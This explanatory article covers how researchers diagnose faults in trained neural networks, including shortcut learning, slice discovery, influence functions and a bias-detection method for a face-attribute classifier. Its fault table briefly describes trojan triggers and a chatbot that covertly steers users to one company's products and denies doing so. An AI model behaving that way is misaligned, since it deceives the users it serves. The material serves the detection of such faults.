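# Diagnosing trained neural networks, compared with visualisation and post-hoc explanation

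## What it means to diagnose a trained network

Diagnosing a trained neural network means examining it for a stated fault or internal property, in order to reach a finding that a test could refute. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often millions or billions, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Nobody can read these numbers as one reads source code, so researchers need other ways to find out what a network has learned, and diagnosis is one of them. The most closely related methods are visualisation, which turns what a network responds to into a picture, and post-hoc explanation, which gives an account of a network's outputs after training has ended. The name "network diagnosis" came into use around 2018 in papers on image classifiers, and researchers now pursue the same aim with language models.

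Diagnosis can reveal faults that a network's error rate doesn't show. *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2018) describes a network trained on photographs of celebrities to recognise attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Its error rate on lipstick was 8.1%, below its average of 11.1%. But when the researchers covered the mouths on two of the faces or pasted in different ones, the lipstick score hardly changed, because the network was taking its evidence from elsewhere on the face.

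Editing the mouth in a photograph reveals this, but only to someone who has thought to check the mouth, and a classifier with dozens of outputs leaves a great many things to check. Testing more photographs from the same collection would not reveal it, because whatever the network relies on probably accompanies lipstick in those photographs too. The alternative is to look inside the network and find out which patterns contribute to the lipstick score. Researchers call an examination black-box if it needs only the network's inputs and outputs, as the test with edited photographs does, and white-box if it needs access to the internals.

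### Layers, weights and activations

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit with three inputs this is

activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and σ is the fixed function. One common choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In a small example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the sum comes to −2.0, the sigmoid turns it into about 0.12, and 0.12 is what the next layer receives. Weights stay fixed once training is over, whereas activations change with every input. A diagnosis can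 examine either.

Most early work on diagnosis concerned convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for images. A CNN uses convolutional filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at each position. Each filter's output is a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter. AlexNet, the network in the lipstick study, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as 62 million adjustable numbers. In AlexNet's first layer, 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels move over a 227 by 227 image in steps of four pixels. Each filter produces a map of 55 by 55 activations, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55, so the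 layer produces 290,400 activations for a single photograph.

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a network encodes something about its input. Representations rarely divide neatly into separate features. Filters in the early layers mostly respond to edges and other simple shapes, but a filter in a late layer may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal, and the network contains no label identifying it as a detector of either.

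Training runs the network on labelled examples, called the training set, and measures the error in its outputs. For each weight, it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error would change if that weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many times. After training, researchers can hold the weights fixed and use the same method to calculate how much the lipstick score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or one internal activation rose. Many visualisation and diagnostic methods start from these gradients.

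Developers judge a trained network on a test set, examples that they kept out of training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that they usually get the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. This is a sound way to detect a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it works poorly when the network has learned something peculiar to the collection. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so testing the model on other patients from the same records would only have confirmed the pattern. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

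A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. The lipstick classifier had learned at least one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that two models can behave identically even though one uses a sound mechanism and the other a brittle one. No score that depends on behaviour over the same inputs can distinguish them.

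### Diagnosis, visualisation and post-hoc explanation

The three approaches differ most clearly in what would count as their being wrong.

| | Question | Starts from | Delivers | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network diagnosis | Does this network have this fault or property? | A trained network, a kind of fault to look for, and a standard of what is correct | A statement about the network, such as "the lipstick score does not depend on the mouth" | An experiment in which the network behaves otherwise |
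| Visualisation | What does this unit respond to, or which parts of this input mattered? | A trained network and a chosen unit or input | A picture for a person to interpret | Little in the picture itself; a control can discredit the method, for instance if a network with random weights yields much the same picture |
| Post-hoc explanation | Why did the network give this output? | A trained network, sometimes only its outputs, and usually one input | An account in words, rules, weighted features or similar cases | An output that departs from what the account implies |

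Diagnosis, visualisation and post-hoc explanation overlap. Lipton divides the field into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). He counts visualisation as post-hoc explanation, along with verbal explanations, explanations by similar example, and simple models that imitate a network near one input. Diagnosis is also post-hoc in timing, since it begins after a network has finished training.

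Post-hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained, so nobody has to redesign it or give up any accuracy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that courts may need an explanation of a model long after its developers built it. But ordinary training does not prepare a network for being explained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that because training optimises only for prediction, it does nothing to couple the variables of a later explanation to the prediction itself. Post-hoc methods can still succeed, but nothing guarantees that they will. Lipton gives the example of one model that plays a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, that comments on the first model's strategy. The commentary may sound plausible and still not describe what the playing model does.

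An explanation of that sort can also fit every output and still misdescribe the mechanism, so the last cell of the table is a weaker check than it looks. The same is true of a surrogate model, a simpler model that a researcher fits to imitate a network and then studies in its place. A close match between their outputs is only indirect evidence that the surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the network.

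It is often unclear what a picture is meant to show about a network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells a thought experiment about a unit that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A common visualisation technique searches for the image that activates a unit most strongly. For this unit, the search may end at a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that the unit responds to in practice. The square is a correct solution to the mathematical problem, but it would mislead anyone who thought it showed the unit's normal behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos worry in particular about how persuasive such images are. A striking image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and a researcher who inspects a handful of images can easily find what they expected.

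### Where the name comes from

Researchers used the word "diagnose" before anyone treated diagnosis as a separate family of methods. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for helping experts to "understand, diagnose, and refine" CNNs by looking at visualisations of them.

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, gave it a section of its own. Their survey treats visualisation as the most direct way to explore a network, and then turns to methods that "go beyond the visualization" and diagnose the network's representations. They sort these methods, roughly by their own account, into five directions:

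- Analysis of a network's features from a global view. Studies of this kind examine what each filter responds to, how well filters that a network learned for one task transfer to another, and how images of different categories spread out in the space of a layer's activations.
- Extraction of the image regions that contribute directly to an output. Attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its estimated importance, belong here, and so does LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around a single input.
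- Estimation of vulnerable points. The typical aim is to find the smallest disturbance of an image that changes the network's prediction. Zhang and Zhu also include influence functions, which link a prediction to the training examples behind it and can help to repair the training set.
- Refinement of a network after analysis of its feature space. In one method, Lakkaraju and colleagues divided that space into thousands of regions and showed people sample images from each. A region that mixed different kinds of object pointed to a flaw in the representation.
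- Discovery of biased representations. This is the direction of the lipstick study, which compared the relations between attributes inside the network with the relations that people consider correct.

The contrast between "active" and "passive" comes from the same group of researchers, and it shifted slightly within a year. In the lipstick paper, Zhang and colleagues apply "actively" to methods that retrieve patterns for particular objects or parts from a network's middle layers, and "passive" to visualisation of whatever patterns are there. "Model diagnosis" has a separate heading. By December, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had merged the two into "active network diagnosis", and *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018) repeats the phrase. Neither paper defines the words, which stay in quotation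 marks. The idea seems to be that diagnosis involves searching for something in particular, whereas visualisation displays a pattern for the viewer to interpret. The lipstick paper also draws a more practical contrast between visualisation, which requires people to check the network's representation image by image, and its own method, which screens all the attributes in one batch.

Diagnosis was never clearly separate from visualisation or post-hoc explanation, though. Attribution maps are pictures of single inputs, and it is hard to see what makes them less passive than other pictures. Zhang and Zhu concede that extracting image regions is "similar to the visualization of CNNs", and they describe visualisation as a technical foundation for many diagnostic approaches. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* counts LIME and SHAP as diagnosis. Both are general methods for finding the parts of an input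 behind a specific prediction. Two years earlier, Lipton had classed LIME and saliency maps (another name for attribution maps) as post-hoc explanation.

Surrogate models have also been used for diagnosis as well as explanation. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) discuss "network visualization" and "network diagnosis" under separate headings, and then use a surrogate to diagnose a network. They train a second network, the explainer, to approximate the original's score as a weighted sum of visual concepts, such as the head and wing of a bird. They treat weights that conflict with common sense as a sign of a problem in the original network, but the problem could equally be in the explainer. Chen and colleagues report that they had to add a correction to the explainer's training because it otherwise tends to rely on a few concepts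 and ignore the rest.

The 2020 survey by Yu Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues uses "passive" and "active" differently from the 2018 papers by Quanshi Zhang and his co-authors. In the survey, a passive method explains an already trained network, and an active one changes the architecture or the training process to make the network easier to interpret. LIME and influence functions, which the 2018 papers class as diagnosis, are passive in this scheme, as are most methods in the field.

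Software engineers use "diagnosis" in another sense. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes DEFault++, a tool that detects faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and uses evidence from the training run to trace them to a root cause. This is closer to debugging a program than to asking what a finished network has learned. The paper also tests whether the tool's diagnosis depends on the evidence it reports to developers, a concern shared with the interpretability literature.

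### A finding that a test could refute

The same technique can appear under the name of diagnosis, visualisation or post-hoc explanation, so it is more useful to classify work by its result than by its technique. A diagnosis is a statement about the network that someone could test and find false. A picture or stand-in model that a person still has to interpret is not a diagnosis, whatever method produced it. For example, a heat map with red patches around the eyes of a face is a visualisation, but it might suggest that covering the mouth will leave the lipstick score unchanged. That statement is a diagnosis because anyone with the network and an image editor can test it.

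The five directions of 2018 meet this rule to different degrees. The search for vulnerable points meets it fully, since one can feed the disturbed image to the network and see whether the prediction changes. The extraction of image regions mostly does not, unless somebody also states what would happen if those regions changed. The extracted regions can still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos write that an interpretability method need not test a hypothesis itself and can instead supply the intuition for one that researchers then test by other means.

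The main argument for drawing the line here is practical. People want a diagnosis so they can collect different training data, change the network or keep it out of a hospital, and they need a way to find out if the diagnosis is false before they act on it. Jeong (2026) makes a related point by analogy in *Model Medicine*, writing that knowing where the liver is and what it looks like does not tell a doctor how to diagnose hepatitis. His proposal for a clinical science of AI models is still largely conceptual, including three of the five layers of his diagnostic framework.

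An example from Lee and colleagues illustrates what a test has to do. A network translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gendered article, and it uses the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a neuron whose activation determines the article. The neuron might encode "doctor", in which case the network assigns gender by profession, which is a bias. Or it might encode "male", in which case the network is only using a gender it inferred from the sentence. Both readings fit all the training data, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish them, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor might. The claim that the neuron encodes profession becomes a full diagnosis once it includes a prediction for that sentence.

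The rule is hard to meet for two reasons. First, a fault is a departure from some standard, and the network cannot supply that standard. People have to decide which evidence is proper for judging lipstick, and the lipstick study calls defining such ground truth an open problem. Second, few existing methods reliably produce the required kind of finding. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible across runs and inputs, and predictive of unobserved behaviour. They rated four common families of method against these criteria and found none that met all three. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activity, passed on reproducibility and were rated "maybe" on the other two. Attention weights, which record how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input and which many papers have presented as explanations,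 failed all three.

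## Which faults a diagnosis looks for, and how to find where they occur

Anyone diagnosing a network has to decide what kind of fault to look for, because different faults show up in different places, and some never show up on a test set. The table lists the main kinds, with a simplified example of each.

| Fault | Example | Would an ordinary test set expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: a cue with no proper connection to the task | A network recognises collapsed lungs in X-rays by the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment | Seldom from the accuracy alone, since drains accompany collapsed lungs in the test images too |
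| Blind spot: a relation relevant to the task that the network has failed to encode | A face classifier has encoded no link between lipstick and heavy make-up | Seldom, if other cues lead to the right answer |
| Failure mode: a describable kind of input on which the network tends to err | A classifier of animals often gets white cats on grass wrong | The errors are there, but somebody has to notice what they have in common |
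| Adversarial example: an input that a tiny, deliberate change pushes to a different answer | A change too small to see turns "dog" into "fish" | No, because nobody has altered the test images |
| Trojan: a planted association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output | A stop sign with a small yellow sticker comes out as a speed limit | No, unless the trigger happens to be in the test images |
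| Shifted decision threshold: sensible scores with the cut-off in the wrong place | A scan counts as diseased only above a score of 0.9, although 0.5 would separate the patients better | Usually, if developers count missed cases and false alarms separately |
| Concealed behaviour: something a language model does under certain conditions and does not disclose | A chatbot steers users towards one company's products, and denies it if they ask | Seldom, because the test would have to reproduce the conditions |

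A test set may not contain the inputs that trigger a fault. If a yellow sticker on a stop sign triggers a trojan, the test set won't include signs with that sticker unless someone already suspects the trojan, so researchers have to construct such inputs or look inside the network. (Benchmarks for trojans and concealed behaviours use faults that researchers planted, so that they know what a diagnosis should find.) With shortcuts and failure modes, the test set often does contain revealing inputs, but too few to change the overall score much. Developers can look for these faults using only the network's outputs and some labelled examples, so it makes sense to start with them.

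Diagnosis also covers internal properties that are not faults, such as what a unit encodes or how well a layer's features would serve a different task. A test set for the original task doesn't measure either property. To study what a unit encodes, a researcher might claim that a filter in a late layer responds to dogs' heads, then test the claim on new images. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues measured how well features transfer to a different task by copying the first few layers of a trained network into a new one, freezing them, and training the remaining layers on other categories of image. The earliest layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, while later layers did worse.

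### Slices with unusual error

A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable feature, such as X-rays of patients without chest drains. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 test images with 95% accuracy but gets only 60% right in one slice of 200 images. That slice contains 80 of the 500 errors, and its error rate is 40%, compared with about 4.3% for the other images. Yet removing the whole slice from the test set would raise the accuracy only to 95.7%, so a developer who watches the overall score has little reason to suspect a problem.

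*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, defines an error attribute as one for which

e(images of class y with the attribute) ≫ e(images of class y without it)

where e is the error rate. The comparison stays within one class because a slice could otherwise look bad merely by containing more images of a difficult class. How much worse counts as "much worse" is a matter of choice. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, require a drop in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points.

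If somebody has recorded the attribute, finding the slice only takes sorting and counting. But a hospital may not record whether a drain is visible in an X-ray, and nobody can record every attribute that might matter. Slice discovery methods therefore work from the inputs themselves. Most first turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. Each input is then a point in a space, often called a feature space, and the method searches for regions where errors are common. The embedding can be the activations in one of the network's own layers or the output of another network.

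### Errors made with high confidence

Classifiers usually give each answer a confidence score, but some errors have high scores, so a search limited to low-scoring answers will miss them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier whose training images show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Because colour separates the two perfectly, the classifier may learn to use colour alone, and it will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

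Their method searches for such errors with a limited number of human labels. The user picks a class for which false positives would be harmful, and the search covers the inputs that the model assigned to that class with a confidence above some threshold (0.65 in the experiments). An algorithm first divides these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then draws an input from each group, and a person supplies the correct label. After that, it favours groups that have yielded many errors, with a bonus for groups it has sampled little. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Here the rewards also fall as a group runs out of errors, and the algorithm allows for that.

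In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and trained models only on black dogs and non-black cats. The search could obtain labels for 20% of the candidates. It sampled often from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, which the training data had covered. It outperformed random sampling, sampling by lowest confidence, and sampling the inputs that least resembled the training data.

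The method works only if errors cluster together and the available features can describe the clusters. If the features didn't include colour, for instance, the white dogs would not form a group. In the 2016 paper, the features were the words of a text or small patches of an image, and the algorithm treated the model as a black box, although Zhang and Zhu's survey described the method as dividing a network's feature space. The results in the main paper are for decision trees, a simpler kind of model, and the neural network results are in an appendix.

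### Finding and describing slices automatically

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, needs no human answers during the search. It takes a set of labelled inputs and the network's predictions for them, and proceeds in three steps:

1. A separate network turns each input into an embedding. For ordinary photographs this is CLIP, a network trained on images and captions so that an image and a phrase that fits it end up close together. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers used similar networks trained on medical reports.
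2. A statistical model sorts the embeddings into slices. It favours groups whose members lie close together, share a true label and received the same prediction.
3. The method averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and looks up the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left.

The sorting in the second step uses the following quantity, which the algorithm adds up over all slices for each image:

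P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

It then adjusts the slices until the images, taken together, are as probable as it can make them. A high value of the setting γ gives groups with very uniform errors that may have little else in common, while a low value gives groups that look alike but may contain few errors.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. They created the slices by making one subclass rare in the training data, tying the correct answer to an unrelated attribute, or mislabelling part of a subclass. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first out of thousands named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Because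 Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, a search that finds no weak slices is poor evidence that a network has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared embeddings. In tests with trained networks on photographs, precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the network's own activations, which several earlier methods had used, than with CLIP. Precision here means the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered slice that belonged to the planted one. The gap was much smaller where the network had learned to rely on an unrelated attribute, presumably because a network that uses chest drains has to encode them. In those cases, a very simple method that just sorts the images by true label and prediction beat Domino's statistical model.

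Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, suggest why a network's own activations can mislead. A network trained to tell old faces from young ones, on data with very few old women, may have memorised those few. Its activations for them will then differ from its activations for old women it has never seen. An embedding from a separate model, CLIP, keeps the two groups together, but the slices then reflect distinctions that CLIP makes and the network under examination may not. A later method, LADDER, tries to get the benefits of both. According to *CASPER* (2026), it projects the classifier's own embeddings into a space that images share with text.

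### Failures as directions

Jain and colleagues look for a direction in CLIP's space along which images become harder for the network. For each class, they take images that the network did not train on and mark each one according to whether the network got it right. They then fit a linear classifier that predicts this mark from the embedding x:

score = w · x + b

The list of weights w points from the region with many errors towards the region with few. The network will probably misclassify images with very negative scores, and the method treats these images as typical of the failure. The method can also use w to describe the failure in words. It starts from a generic caption such as "a photo of a cat", tries more specific ones, and picks the caption whose added detail points most strongly towards the errors. For one deliberately weak animal classifier, it identified white cats on grass as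 hard and brown cats as easy.

The linear classifier also measures how systematic the errors are. If it predicts the network's errors well on images it was not fitted to, the errors must have something in common. If it does no better than chance, the errors may be scattered, or they may share something that a linear boundary in CLIP's space cannot capture.

In their main test, Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images, but 89% of the images the method flagged as errors. The linear classifier's accuracy rose when the researchers strengthened the link between age and gender, and fell when they weakened it. In another test, they used twenty broad categories, such as aquatic mammals, and removed from each most of the training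 images of one subclass, such as beavers. The caption for that subclass was the top description of the errors in 80% of the categories, and among the top two in 95%.

These captions came from a list that already contained the right answer, which makes the naming task easier than it would be in practice. The method also finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second, less prominent failure mode. Any method that searches a great many groups will find some that look bad by chance, so *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats discovered slices as candidates that need separate validation.

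### Weaknesses of language models

A language model benchmark usually gives a single score too, and recent systems break that score down in much the same way. The categories are harder to choose because a single question, such as one about compound interest, may require several abilities.

*EvalTree* (2025) describes a system that arranges the questions of a benchmark into a tree. A language model describes the capability each question requires, and the system turns these descriptions into embeddings. It uses them to divide the full set of questions into clusters, then divides the clusters again, down to single questions. A language model summarises each branch, and the system scores the model under examination on every branch. A model might do well on mathematics as a whole but badly on one small branch of it. The system builds the tree from the questions alone, however, so a weakness that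 appears across subjects, such as overlooking the last condition in a long question, might not have its own branch.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) starts from a model's wrong answers. ErrorMap turns them into a plain-language taxonomy of the ways the model fails. The paper applies ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets and releases the result as ErrorAtlas, a general catalogue of failures that others can use to compare models. ErrorMap needs only text, so it works with any language model, including one whose weights are secret. For the same reason, its categories are best read as descriptions of the answers. "Overlooked a condition" may describe an answer accurately even if that is not what happened inside the network.

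### Tracing an error to training examples

Once developers know where a network goes wrong, they may want to know which training examples are responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train the network again and see whether the error goes away, but doing this for every example would be far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into wider use in machine learning, with this formula for the influence of a training example z on a test example z_test:

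I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures the error on one example. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, with one number for each of the network's weights, and ∇L(z_test) is the same for the test example. The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

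When training has fully converged, the loss gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Giving z slightly more importance, by an amount ε, upsets this balance, and the weights move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z) to restore it, where H is the Hessian. Multiplying this movement by the test example's gradient gives the change in the test loss, εI. Removing z from a training set of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −I/n.

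Suppose a network has a single weight, the gradient is 2 on the training example and 3 on the test example, the Hessian is 4, and there are 1,000 training examples. The influence is −3 × ¼ × 2 = −1.5, so removing the training example would raise the test loss by about 0.0015, which means the example was slightly helpful. With a Hessian of 40, the effect would be a tenth as large, because the loss on the other examples would limit the weight's movement more.

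Most of the computation comes from the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. AlexNet has 62 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 3.8 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the Hessian by repeatedly multiplying it by lists of numbers to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test). Each multiplication takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. The approximation is needed only once per test example, and each training example then requires only its own gradient and one more multiplication.

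Koh and Liang demonstrate this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The data contained 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the trained model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature indicating that a patient was a child. But when they calculated influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This is a good example of a diagnosis, although the model was a logistic regression, which satisfies the formula's assumptions much better than a neural network does.

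### How far to trust influence estimates

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang tested it anyway on a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, by removing each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn and retraining. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

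Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network about the size of Koh and Liang's, and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. When the small network was trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, its correlation fell to 0.41. Correlations were mostly higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, they were below 0.15 for both test images tried.

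But part of the problem may be the comparison itself. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change a network much. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image moved by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They suggest removing groups of examples instead.

Later work also changed researchers' understanding of what these estimates measure. In practice, researchers add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, a step called damping. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives what the damped estimate approximates, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the idea to language models. The estimate approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network to do better or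 worse on one training example while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to what they were. This quantity is meaningful, but it differs from the result of retraining without the example.

The most accurate recent method does not assume that training has converged. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every update made during training to calculate how the final loss would respond to a small change in the importance of each example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by retraining networks without a random 1% of the data. For a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion weights that they fine-tuned (trained further after its initial training), the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than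 chance. The method takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, for every test example.

The method has had problems with language models trained from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed that problem, but the correlation with retraining was still only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps with the larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. Even there, the ranking of individual blocks of text applied to only one training run, since the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09 when the random seed, batch size or optimiser changed.

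Findings about kinds of data held up better in the same experiments. Worked examples of arithmetic were consistently over-represented among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples for part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Some of this effect may come from the format, which the worked examples shared with the test problems. These results suggest that "this kind of training data matters" is a safer diagnosis than "this example caused the error". It is also more useful, because developers normally go on to train another network rather than repeat the same run.

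The choice of method also matters. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods for finding the training data behind a model's output, using seven language models. Some used gradients, some used the model's internal activity, and others measured only how similar two texts were. Agreement between different kinds of method was low and varied with the task. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe finding this data as "a fundamental open problem".

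### The cause of a slice

Finding a slice with unusual error shows developers where a network fails but not why. Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed test cases for three reasons a network may do badly on a group: the training data contained too few examples of the group, the network relies on a cue that the group lacks, or many of the group's labels were wrong. All three can produce the same 60% accuracy, but they call for different repairs. For example, collecting more images will not help much if the new ones are mislabelled in the same way.

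*CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that many methods describe slices automatically using models that have no connection to the internal workings of the network under examination, so the explanation may be wrong even where the slice is real. It instead looks for slices among the concepts that a network uses to reach its decisions, but this requires a network designed to work through such concepts.

Jain and colleagues found a case of this kind in chest X-rays of patients without an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network they studied sometimes reported one anyway. Front-to-back images made up about 38% of the X-rays but 55% of the errors, which means error rates of roughly 18% for front-to-back images and 9% for the rest. Doctors prefer back-to-front X-rays because they are clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network might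 be using the patient's position as a sign of health, which would be a shortcut. But the images their method flagged were also blurrier and darker, so they may just have been harder to classify.

The two explanations predict different errors in patients who have an effusion. If the images are merely hard to read, the network should also miss more real effusions in front-to-back images. If it treats the position as a sign of illness, it should report effusions more readily in all front-to-back images, and so miss fewer real ones. Counting the errors in both groups of patients would help decide between the explanations, though it would not show which part of the image reveals the position.

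## Checking whether a network uses the wrong evidence: a worked diagnosis

Slice discovery depends on a network making visible mistakes on the available images. A network that has learned a shortcut may make very few mistakes if the shortcut works as well in the test images as it did in training. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the lipstick classifier, designed a diagnosis that needs no test images. It calculates how closely the network links each pair of attributes and compares the result with links that people have stated in advance. For example, most people would say that smiling has nothing to do with black hair, so if the network uses much the same evidence for both, it is probably using the wrong evidence for at least one.

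### From activations to relationships

The researchers choose one layer of the network and write an attribute's score Y on a given image as a weighted sum of that layer's activations x:

Y ≈ v · x + β

Here v holds one weight per activation, v · x is the weighted sum, and β is a constant. This works because AlexNet's units use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On a particular image, each unit either passes its input on or blocks it, so small changes in x have a proportional effect on Y. The weights are the gradients of the score with respect to the activations, and they differ between images because different units block their inputs.

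A layer can have hundreds of thousands of activations, and most of them matter little to any one attribute. The method therefore keeps a small set for each attribute, the same set on every image, and changes the other weights in v to zero. It looks for the set that minimises

average of (v · x + β − Y)² + λ × (number of activations kept)

The first term measures how badly the shortened sum reproduces the network's score, and λ is the penalty for keeping one more activation. This step is based on how LIME fits its surrogate models.

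The method then compares two attributes on the same image by taking the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

A cosine near 1 means that the same activations raise both scores. A cosine near −1 means that activations that raise one score lower the other, and a cosine near 0 means that the two scores share little evidence.

Repeating this for every training image that shows at least one of the two attributes gives a distribution of cosines, Q. People have meanwhile given the pair a label such as "not related" or "probably positive", and each label has an expected distribution, P. This is a bell curve whose mean and spread come from the network's own cosines, across all the pairs with that label. The mismatch between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

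KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c)) dc

where c runs over the possible cosines from −1 to 1. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to the values that P leads one to expect. To get a feel for the scale, suppose Q is a bell curve of the same width as P, with its mean d standard deviations away. The divergence is then d²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of two gives 2. Averaging over all of an attribute's labelled pairs gives a score for the attribute itself.

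A high divergence indicates a problem, and two thresholds determine how to classify it. Let m be the pair's mean cosine and μ the expected mean. Both classifications require m to differ from μ by more than 0.2. If m also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the network has failed to encode an expected relationship, and the pair is a blind spot. If m lies outside that range, the network has encoded a relationship that conflicts with the expected one, and the method derives a failure mode from the pair.

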